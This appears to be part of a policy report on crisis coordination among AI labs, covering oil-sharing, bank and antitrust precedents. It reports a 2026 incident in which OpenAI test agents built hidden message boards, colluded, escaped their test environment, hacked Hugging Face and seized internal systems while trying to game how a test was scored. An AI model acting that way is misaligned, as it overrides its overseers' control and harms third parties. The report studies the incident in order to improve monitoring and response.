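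## Can competing companies keep a crisis agreement, and is it legal?

Even if a warning reaches every lab in time, the labs still have to agree on a response, keep to it while they compete, and stay within the law. Oil companies and banks have faced the same difficulties. In both industries, governments or international lenders organised the agreement, but each company had some reason to put its own interests first.

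### The oil-sharing plan of 1974

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries they accused of supporting Israel. Importing countries bid against one another for the remaining oil, which pushed prices up further. In November 1974, the United States and 15 other importers agreed on a plan to share oil in the next crisis, according to GAO's *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement in the International Energy Program*, a 1977 report by Congress's auditors. They put a new body in Paris, the International Energy Agency (IEA), in charge of the plan.

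By the early 1980s, the plan required members to hold reserves equal to 90 days of net imports, according to GAO's *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System*. If the group lost at least 7% of its normal supply, each member had to cut its consumption by 7%, or by 10% in a more serious shortage, and the members would share their oil according to a set rule.

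The plan took effect almost automatically once the IEA's staff found that the shortage had reached 7%. Governments could then stop it only by a special majority, so a member with plenty of oil could not block it alone. If a single country lost more than 7% but the group as a whole did not, that country had to absorb the first 7% itself, and the others would share the rest of its loss.

A simplified case with two countries shows how the allocation worked. Each country normally uses 100 barrels of oil a day. Country X imports all its oil, while Country Y produces half of its own. Together they lose 20 barrels a day, or 10% of their combined use.

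- Each country cuts its consumption by 7 barrels, to 93. They now need 186 barrels between them but are receiving only 180.
- The missing 6 barrels come from reserves, in proportion to what each country has to hold. X imports twice as much as Y, so X draws 4 barrels and Y draws 2.
- X is therefore entitled to 89 barrels of fresh supply (93 − 4), and Y to 91 (93 − 2).
- If the exporters cut off only X, it receives 80 barrels while Y still receives 100. Y has to pass 9 barrels to X.

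Governments could do this arithmetic, but they owned few of the tankers, so oil companies would have to redirect their cargoes, sometimes to a competitor's customers. Experts from the companies formed an Industry Supply Advisory Group to help the IEA arrange this, and they rehearsed it in Paris for about six weeks in 1976. Five years later, GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* still found errors in the data, misleading figures for emergency stocks and no comprehensive way to settle price disputes. The lack of a way to settle these disputes was serious because a company that gave up a cargo during a shortage would want the shortage price for it.

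The plan also raised a legal problem, because competitors who meet to decide who gets how much oil look a lot like a cartel. Congress therefore gave the American companies a special antitrust defence in 1975, and they adopted a voluntary agreement under it the following year, according to the Federal Register (1998). According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, a company must have followed the rules and must not have meant to injure competition, and the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can inspect its records. Someone could still sue, but the company could raise the defence in court. GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1988) reports that officials were still trying to widen the protection, including to claims for breach of contract, 14 years after governments signed the plan.

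### Why nobody activated it in 1979

The Iranian revolution interrupted the country's oil exports at the end of 1978. Saudi Arabia and other producers made up some of the loss, so the IEA's members as a group lost less than 7% of their supply. Sweden asked for help under the rule for single countries, but the agency handled the request informally. In March 1979 the members promised to cut demand by about 5%, with patchy results.

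Prices still more than doubled in about a year. Companies and governments feared running short, so they hurried to fill their tanks, which made the shortage worse. The trigger was based on the size of the supply shortfall, but panic buying caused much of the damage. Labs could make a similar mistake if they agreed to act only after a certain number of systems had failed, because each might start protecting itself long before then.

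A memorandum by the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel discusses a decision the IEA adopted in December 1981 on preparing for future disruptions. Over the next few years, IEA members came to prefer a looser method, in which governments release emergency stocks together whenever they agree that a disruption is serious enough.

| Year | Disruption | Joint response |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | A plan to provide 2.5 million barrels a day, mostly from stocks |
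| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels |
| 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | About 183 million barrels, in two releases |
| 2026 | War with Iran, which disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz | 400 million barrels |

The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, so in March 2026 governments had reason to fear a loss well above 7%. They still began by releasing stocks, which suggests the high trigger was not the only reason they had not used the sharing plan.

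Releasing oil stocks is easier to organise than sharing oil. A government can sell its own oil or let companies hold smaller reserves, and nobody has to send a cargo to a competitor. Each barrel released also helps a little, even if other countries release nothing. The ten-day suspension is more like the original plan, because it requires every company to give something up.

Until 1998, the antitrust defence covered only the formal sharing system, according to the Federal Register. Congress amended it to cover the looser method seven years after the first joint release. If labs obtained protection for only one exact procedure, they might likewise find that it did not cover what they needed to do in a real crisis.

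### The Vienna Initiative of 2009

By 2008, Western banks such as UniCredit of Italy and Raiffeisen of Austria owned much of the banking system in central and eastern Europe. When the financial crisis arrived, each had a reason to bring its money home before the others did, because a bank that stayed while its rivals left could be the worst off. But if they all tried to leave, local currencies and borrowers might collapse, and the banks would lose money on the loans they could not call in.

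From January 2009 the banks met in Vienna with their regulators, the governments concerned and international lenders, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD). Seventeen banking groups eventually signed letters covering one or more of Romania, Serbia, Hungary, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Latvia. They generally promised to maintain their exposure (the total amount they had at risk in the country) and to keep their local subsidiaries supplied with capital.

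These commitments depended on the country following its IMF programme, which gave the banks some assurance that the economy would not collapse. The EBRD, the World Bank and the European Investment Bank also pledged €24.5 billion to support banks and businesses in the region, and eventually provided about €33 billion. The letters had little legal force, but the IMF and the central banks checked each bank's exposure. The commitments loosened as the panic passed. In Romania, for example, the banks later had to maintain only 95% of their original exposure.

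Ralph De Haas and three co-authors examined the results in *Foreign Banks and the Vienna Initiative* (2012), using data on 1,294 banks. Domestic and foreign banks both cut the growth of their lending sharply in 2008 and 2009, but foreign banks that took part in the initiative were relatively stable lenders. De Haas and colleagues found no evidence that banks kept their promises in the five countries by taking money out of neighbouring ones.

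The organisers approached large banks that mattered to each country, so the banks that signed were not a random sample. They often had long-term plans in the region and expensive branch networks to protect, and might have kept lending without signing anything. The absence of a side effect on neighbouring countries also fits this explanation, since a bank committed to the region would probably be steady wherever it operated. A better test would compare similar banks that signed or did not sign for reasons unrelated to their plans, but there were few such pairs in the crisis.

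A promise about exposure also isn't quite a promise to lend, since a bank could meet it by buying government bonds while turning away local businesses. De Haas and colleagues worked for the EBRD and the IMF, which had helped organise the initiative.

Still, the letters probably helped, because they addressed a real fear about what other banks would do, and the IMF could see whether each bank was complying. But the signatories were in a better position than labs would be. They were keeping a business they already wanted to keep, and public lenders shared some of the cost. Nobody has offered to support a lab that loses ten days of research, and no equivalent of the IMF checks on labs.

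### What American antitrust law makes risky

The banks promised to keep supplying their customers. Courts and antitrust regulators would be much more suspicious of an agreement among labs to slow down, because it would restrict what the labs produce.

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", such as those between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that loses a private case may have to pay three times the damage it caused, and the Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes.

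A joint limit on AI development could fall into the first group. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by contributors who advised on a bill they recommend, warns that even a coordinated plan to limit early access to new models could resemble a restriction on output. It adds that public safety arguments are also weak under the rule of reason.

In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that safety justified an agreement to limit competition. A professional society for engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price before a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant may show that an agreement helps competition, but can't argue that competition itself is a bad idea in its industry. Labs could reply that their agreement only repaired a shared fault and let them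 compete with safer products. That argument would be stronger for a ten-day agreement than for an indefinite slowdown.

Sharing technical information about a danger carries much less antitrust risk, provided the labs leave out prices, launch dates and business plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC publicly told companies that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Congress protected such sharing by law the following year.

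| What the labs do | Likely risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Agree on a long-term limit on how fast they develop models | High; it resembles a restriction on output |
| Agree to suspend one activity while they repair a shared fault | Uncertain; a short, narrow suspension is easier to defend |
| Set common safety standards or test models together | Usually lower, if rivals can take part on fair terms |
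| Share details of a fault and how to repair it | Low, if they leave out commercial plans |
| Ask the government for a law or an exemption | Very low |
| Decide separately to stop, without an agreement | Very low |

Government approval does not necessarily make a private agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly bought surplus petrol to support its price. The companies pointed out that officials had known about the purchases and approved of them, but the Court held that only Congress could have given them immunity. In the ten-day suspension, a friendly telephone call from the US agency might therefore give Labs A to D less protection than they hoped.

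The legal uncertainty has limited what AI companies discuss with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, a safety organisation whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, helps companies share some information. But its director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. According to Just Security, antitrust worries had kept them from any discussion of how to counter it.

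There is also less official guidance than before. In late 2024, the agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked the public for ideas about a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear protection for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, and the Mercatus Center recommended guidance on safety testing and common standards.

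Some lawyers think the problem is smaller than the labs suggest. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that labs can already work together in several ways, with different degrees of legal protection. Both views could be right, because a cautious company lawyer may forbid a conversation that a court would have allowed. A lab that does not want to help a competitor may also find this advice convenient.

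### How European law compares

The wording of the EU's rule is similar. Article 101 of its main treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including agreements to limit "technical development". The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking this rule.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The carmakers were allowed to cooperate on some technical questions, but the Commission objected when they used the meetings to avoid competing to make a better product.

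But EU law gives companies a clearer way to argue that an agreement does more good than harm. They must show that the agreement improves products or promotes progress, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is necessary, and that substantial competition remains. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement on these grounds between washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefits to society as well as buyers' savings.

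A short suspension to repair a dangerous fault might meet these conditions if the labs could show that repairing it separately would not work. A general limit on progress would be harder to justify, because they would have to show that customers gained from a restriction on the product they were paying for. Companies normally judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions, and risk a fine if they are wrong. In April 2020, however, the Commission sent drug makers a letter of reassurance about cooperation to prevent shortages, so it can act quickly in an emergency.

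### The request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the leading labs to slow down together. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), he wrote that the US government did not need to join the labs' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed federal safety standards but said his company did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Three days later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already cooperating.

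Altman and Amodei may have had different activities in mind. Labs can share test results and improve their own safeguards under existing law, as Altman suggested. But Amodei also wanted them to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" (quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026), and that kind of agreement carries the most legal risk. Even a waiver that let the labs talk would not necessarily protect a limit they agreed on.

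The idea was poorly received in Washington. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Ferguson, who was giving a personal opinion, worried that new rules would keep out smaller competitors. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, rather than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

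On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting Amodei's proposal, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to labs asking the government for rules or an exemption.

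The plaintiffs will have to show that the leaders reached an agreement, rather than merely expressed similar opinions, and that the agreement harmed them. Harm will be hard to show if the companies keep releasing better models. Press reports up to early December mention no ruling. Even a weak lawsuit can affect behaviour, because lawyers at a fifth company may now advise its chief executive not to discuss slowing down publicly.

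In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to industries' long history of using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive agreements, and another preferred direct regulation of AI. A third worried that agencies would have to weigh safety against competition, which they are not equipped to do. In the published answers, only one expert was open to an exemption as well as guidance.

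The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts and did not name them beside their answers, so this is a collection of informed opinions, not a survey. The guidance the experts preferred would not prevent customers or state governments from suing, because a Justice Department statement describes only the department's own intentions. An official answer about a specific plan often takes months, although during the pandemic the agencies promised answers within a week and issued several to medical suppliers in April 2020.

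The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, would go further. It would protect companies that share information about certain serious AI risks or coordinate a delay in developing or releasing a model. The risks include a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or switch off an AI system, so the fault in the ten-day suspension might qualify. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay and, if someone sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address the risk. A court could still stop them if their plan was likely to make the danger worse.

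### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

The United States already has a general procedure for protecting emergency agreements between competitors. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president or a delegated official invite companies to make a voluntary agreement when conditions may threaten national defence. The Act defines national defence to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Early oil agreements could also use this law, until Congress replaced that protection with the special defence for the IEA's plan, according to the amendment notes on CounselStack.

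Government officials must announce and chair the meetings, keep a transcript, and let the Justice Department and the FTC attend. The Attorney General must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the approved plan have a defence against antitrust claims, and sometimes against breach-of-contract claims. They lose the antitrust defence if they acted in order to break the law. An agreement lasts up to five years, and officials can renew it.

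FEMA used section 708 during the pandemic to let companies coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, but the agreement did not take effect until 17 August, and the first detailed plan, for protective equipment, came later that year. A five-month delay was too long for the worst early shortages and would make an agreement useless for a ten-day suspension. Shipping companies use the law better, through standing agreements to provide vessels to the military in a war, with most of the terms settled beforehand.

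Section 708 has no expiry date, unlike much of the rest of the Act, but it relies on a definition of national defence in a part that Congress has to renew. It does not mention AI, and officials have mostly used it to increase supplies. The president could argue that hidden instructions in widely used software threaten critical infrastructure, but using the law to hold back research would be new, and this administration has shown little enthusiasm for the idea.

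A standing agreement could require the US agency to confirm a fault and call the labs together, and it could authorise a suspension of specific activities for up to ten days. This would give Labs A to D a defence in American courts but would not protect them from the European Commission. Lab E would still need permission from Beijing.

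## What happened when AI incidents crossed company lines in 2026?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For a week after the attack ended, neither company knew that both were dealing with the same incident. This was a bigger obstacle to coordination than antitrust law, because companies can discuss a break-in with little legal risk.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. Each agent in the test was a separate copy of a model with its own task. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

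Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with tests of this kind. OpenAI reported in August that the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

### Who knew what, and when

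| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to ExploitGym, and the on-call team let the test continue | Nothing |
| 5 to 7 July | Agents had taken over an internal software service; staff repaired it and restarted the tests | Nothing |
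| 11 to 13 July | Nothing about the attack on Hugging Face | An intruder was in its systems; it cut off access on 13 July |
| 16 and 17 July | Only what Hugging Face had announced | What the intruder had done, but not whose model it was |
| 19 July | Agents were misusing its internal systems; it began stopping the tests | Still not whose model it was |
| 20 July | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | The same |

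The date of detection is slightly uncertain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates it only to "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. Both could be roughly right if software flagged the intrusion at the weekend and staff took it up on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

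OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, wanting to know whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data there. OpenAI's technical report dates this contact to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

Three days later, OpenAI's staff were investigating what looked like a separate problem. They found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that their agents had stored with an outside service, and told Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. It had also come across the same storage account in its investigation, along with the network name of one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

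Hugging Face therefore had a clue pointing to OpenAI, although neither company has said when Hugging Face found it. If it already had the clue on 17 July, a longer conversation that day might have settled the matter. The delay did some harm. The attack on Hugging Face was over, but agents were still active inside OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained full control of one of its research computing clusters.

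### Who told whom, and who was in charge

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company went to the FBI, but the date was still unknown at the end of the month. Other companies had to wait for OpenAI to work out what had happened. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement to say that the agents had used four accounts on four other services in the incident, and that it was still notifying the owners of affected services. The agents had begun using one of those accounts by 9 July.

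Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could give the other orders. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off. Under PPD-41, the FBI could gather evidence but was not responsible for running either company's repairs.

Once they had made the connection, the two companies cooperated well. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found out, and Hugging Face's chief executive said publicly that he saw no malicious intent. This is encouraging, but OpenAI would have had trouble keeping its role secret, because Hugging Face already had OpenAI's network name in its evidence and law enforcement was involved. A lab that expected nobody to trace an attack might behave differently.

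The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. One likely reason is that the law's main offences require a person to act knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Schneier also wrote that if the model had come from a Chinese company, "This would be an international crisis." He may well be right, because Hugging Face identified the attacker only after OpenAI called about something else, and an American victim could not count on such a call from a Chinese lab.

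### Why the investigators used a Chinese model

Hugging Face had far too many recorded actions for its staff to read quickly, so it wanted AI to do most of the analysis. It first tried leading commercial models hosted by their providers. The analysis required showing the models the attacker's commands and code, and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused "a large part of that work".

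Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai that anyone can download. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It ran the model on its own machines, so the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

Each company's decision made sense separately. Anthropic had good reason not to let strangers feed attack code to its models. OpenAI had switched off some of its filters to measure what its models could do without them. But together, these decisions left the attacking models with fewer restrictions than the people investigating them. Hugging Face pointed this out at the time but said it was not arguing against safeguards.

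METR's investigators had the same trouble inside OpenAI's offices. They were using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the agents' records, and its cybersecurity filters interfered until OpenAI lifted them. OpenAI could do this easily because it knew who the investigators were. It also gave Hugging Face less restricted access to its models, but only after the two companies had connected their investigations.

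Labs could avoid this problem by approving emergency investigators in advance and agreeing to recognise one another's approvals. Attackers would then try to steal an approved account, so the access would need close monitoring and should probably expire after each incident.

The effect of the refusals is hard to judge because Hugging Face has not said how many hours it lost. But the analysis may have mattered on 20 July, because Hugging Face could recognise OpenAI's list of credentials only if it knew what the intruder had taken. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not turned to a downloadable model.

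### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The people who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen such messages in May. Responders had linked the June alert to agents using an internal service as a message board, but still advised that the test did not need to stop.

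OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Software monitors the models' written reasoning and actions, and pages staff when it finds something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the test continued because nobody was convinced that it had to stop, so pausing by default could make a real difference.

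OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so it may work less well on a different incident. The changes also mostly concern OpenAI's own staff. The new procedure will assign responsibility for decisions that include notifying outsiders "where appropriate", but OpenAI has not published a deadline for notifying them.

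The company also paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold at the end of August. It described the cost and delay as significant. So a leading lab stopped some of its work without any agreement with its rivals, but it did so when the fault was its own, it could see the damage, and the whole industry was watching. In the ten-day suspension, Lab B would instead have to stop because of a fault that Lab A had found.

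Other labs had their own reasons to want the details. METR notes reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more information, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI described much of the attack at the security conference in early August, but did not publish the full report until five weeks after it announced its role.

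### What outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

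On 29 July they had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into the companies' systems, how well OpenAI had investigated and responded, and what the agents did inside OpenAI after 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

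Within those limits, the investigators learned things Hugging Face could not have discovered alone. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions. After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that the main goal was to find out how the test was scored.

METR itself gives most of the reasons for caution. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

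After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the government eventually set up its own group to measure the oil flow. In this case, measuring the damage was left to OpenAI, Hugging Face and the security firms they had hired. Hugging Face's records provide some check on OpenAI's account, but only for what happened in Hugging Face's systems.

### Coordinated disclosure and the Log4Shell flaw

OpenAI did inform one outside company, JFrog, promptly. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the internal service, which ran on JFrog's software. The next day it told JFrog about the flaw the agents had used.

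Security staff have an established custom for reporting software flaws, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, and both sides try to keep the details secret until a fix is ready. If the maintainers take too long, the finder can publish anyway; Google's Project Zero normally gives them 90 days. The custom comes close to shared intent, because both sides want to protect users before attackers learn of the flaw. OpenAI had no equally familiar custom for reporting that its models had found the flaw and used it.

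A flaw called Log4Shell was a harder test of coordinated disclosure in late 2021. It was in Log4j, free software that a huge number of programs used to record their activity, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it privately to Log4j's volunteer maintainers in late November. Its details became public in December, before most users had installed a fix. Quebec's government shut down almost 4,000 of its websites as a precaution while staff checked which were vulnerable.

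Attackers exploited the flaw widely within days, and the maintainers had to issue more fixes after the first. Even so, the US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2022 that attackers had used it less than many experts had predicted. It is unclear how much the custom helped, since the secrecy failed and the emergency fixes and users' own precautions may have mattered more.

Still, although the early publicity disrupted the timing of the response, people knew what to do. The maintainers had to release a fix, and everyone who used Log4j had to install it. Meanwhile, a worried website owner could take the site offline without asking anyone. This protected the site whatever other owners did, much as armed guards protected individual ships off Somalia. In July 2026, by contrast, Hugging Face did not know whom to call.

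### Which failures an agreement could have prevented

The most serious failures happened inside OpenAI. Its staff saw warning signs for weeks but let the test continue in June and restarted it in July. Its monitoring of the models' reasoning did not cover these tests. No agreement with other companies could have forced the on-call team to stop the test. An agreement requiring labs to report certain events, such as agents reaching the internet from a closed test, might have helped indirectly, because someone at OpenAI would have had to watch for those events and know what they meant.

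An agreement could have done more to shorten the week of confusion. If the leading labs had promised to search their own records within a day whenever a company reported an attack by an unknown AI agent, Hugging Face could have sent them the details of the storage account and any suspicious network names on 16 July. OpenAI would probably have recognised them by the next day, and could have stopped the tests before the agents took over its research cluster. The same agreement could have settled in advance how investigators would get access to AI models and what outsiders could examine afterwards.

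To keep these promises, a lab would only have to answer the phone and search its records, not give up any research. The promises would have made a real difference in July, but they are a much easier test of cooperation than the ten-day suspension. A promise to search also helps only if the lab reports honestly what it finds. Hugging Face could have checked OpenAI's reply against the network name in its own evidence, but a victim without such a clue would have to trust a lab that denied the agents were its own.

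## What have AI companies and governments agreed so far?

AI companies have made many safety promises since 2018, some alone and some with governments. To guide a lab in a crisis, a promise needs a purpose, a trigger, an action the lab must take, someone to judge whether the lab has taken it, and a consequence if it hasn't. Nearly all the promises so far have a purpose, but the other parts are often missing, or the lab supplies them itself.

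### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains one of the earliest promises. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of developing AGI would become a race with too little time for safety.

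The clause specifies a purpose, a trigger and a drastic action. But OpenAI decides whether a rival counts as safety-conscious and how close it is to success. If OpenAI didn't want to stop, it could judge the rival slightly too careless, or put its chance of success at 45%, too low to trigger the clause. The charter sets no penalty, and a court would probably not enforce a promise this vague.

OpenAI seems never to have invoked the clause. According to press reports, its board approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, just after dismissing Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei declined. It is unclear whether the directors had the charter in mind. Since then the two companies have competed hard. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was currently winning the AI race. Later that month OpenAI announced a set of new products, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's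 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Other labs would be unwise to count on the clause in a crisis, whatever its formal status.

### Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

In September 2023, AI companies began publishing policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and respond to the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, and that four more joined later. It counted twelve published policies. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement on the companies' behalf, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). One signatory was Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, whose model Hugging Face later used to investigate the break-in it had suffered.

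In Seoul, each company agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a risk below its threshold. But each company writes its own thresholds and does most of its own measuring, so two labs whose models had the same fault could reach different conclusions about whether they had to stop.

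Several labs have also made their promises depend on their competitors.

- Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. *Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.
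- OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger.
- In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

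Labs have reason to want such clauses, since a lab that pauses alone in the stag hunt scores nothing. But most of the clauses only permit a lab to do less when others do, and few commit it to matching others that do more. This could spread a bad decision. If Lab B released a dangerous model without safeguards, Lab A could relax its own rules, and Lab C would then have two precedents. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment might slow this down, since the other labs would know about it and could object.

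Anthropic's condition about being ahead has a different weakness. Labs keep their newest models secret, so the leading lab may not know it is ahead. If each of the top two labs believed the other was slightly ahead, neither would have to delay. Lab C in the ten-day suspension knows it is behind, so a clause like this would not require it to do anything, even though the plan fails unless Lab C takes part.

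Until recently, a lab that ignored its own policy risked little except its reputation. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a policy and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can still weaken its policy if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The law also requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Lab A might have to report agents that switched off their own monitoring. Unless people were in such danger, it would have 15 days to report, and the suspension could be over by then.

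### Showing models to the government before release

In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before their release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, accepted the resulting system. The administration decided not to publish the text of the system, so most of what outsiders know comes from the June order and from people who talked to reporters.

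A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those that developers don't offer for download) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said that the framework did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using tests that may be classified, and a mix of officials carries out the review.

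During the review, the model reportedly stays in a secure environment, and the company's own employees have only limited access to it. If so, a lab may be unable to use its newest model to write code for up to a month, three times as long as the ten-day suspension Lab A wants. But a review begins only when a company submits a model that is almost ready to launch, and a lab could use an unreleased model internally for months before then.

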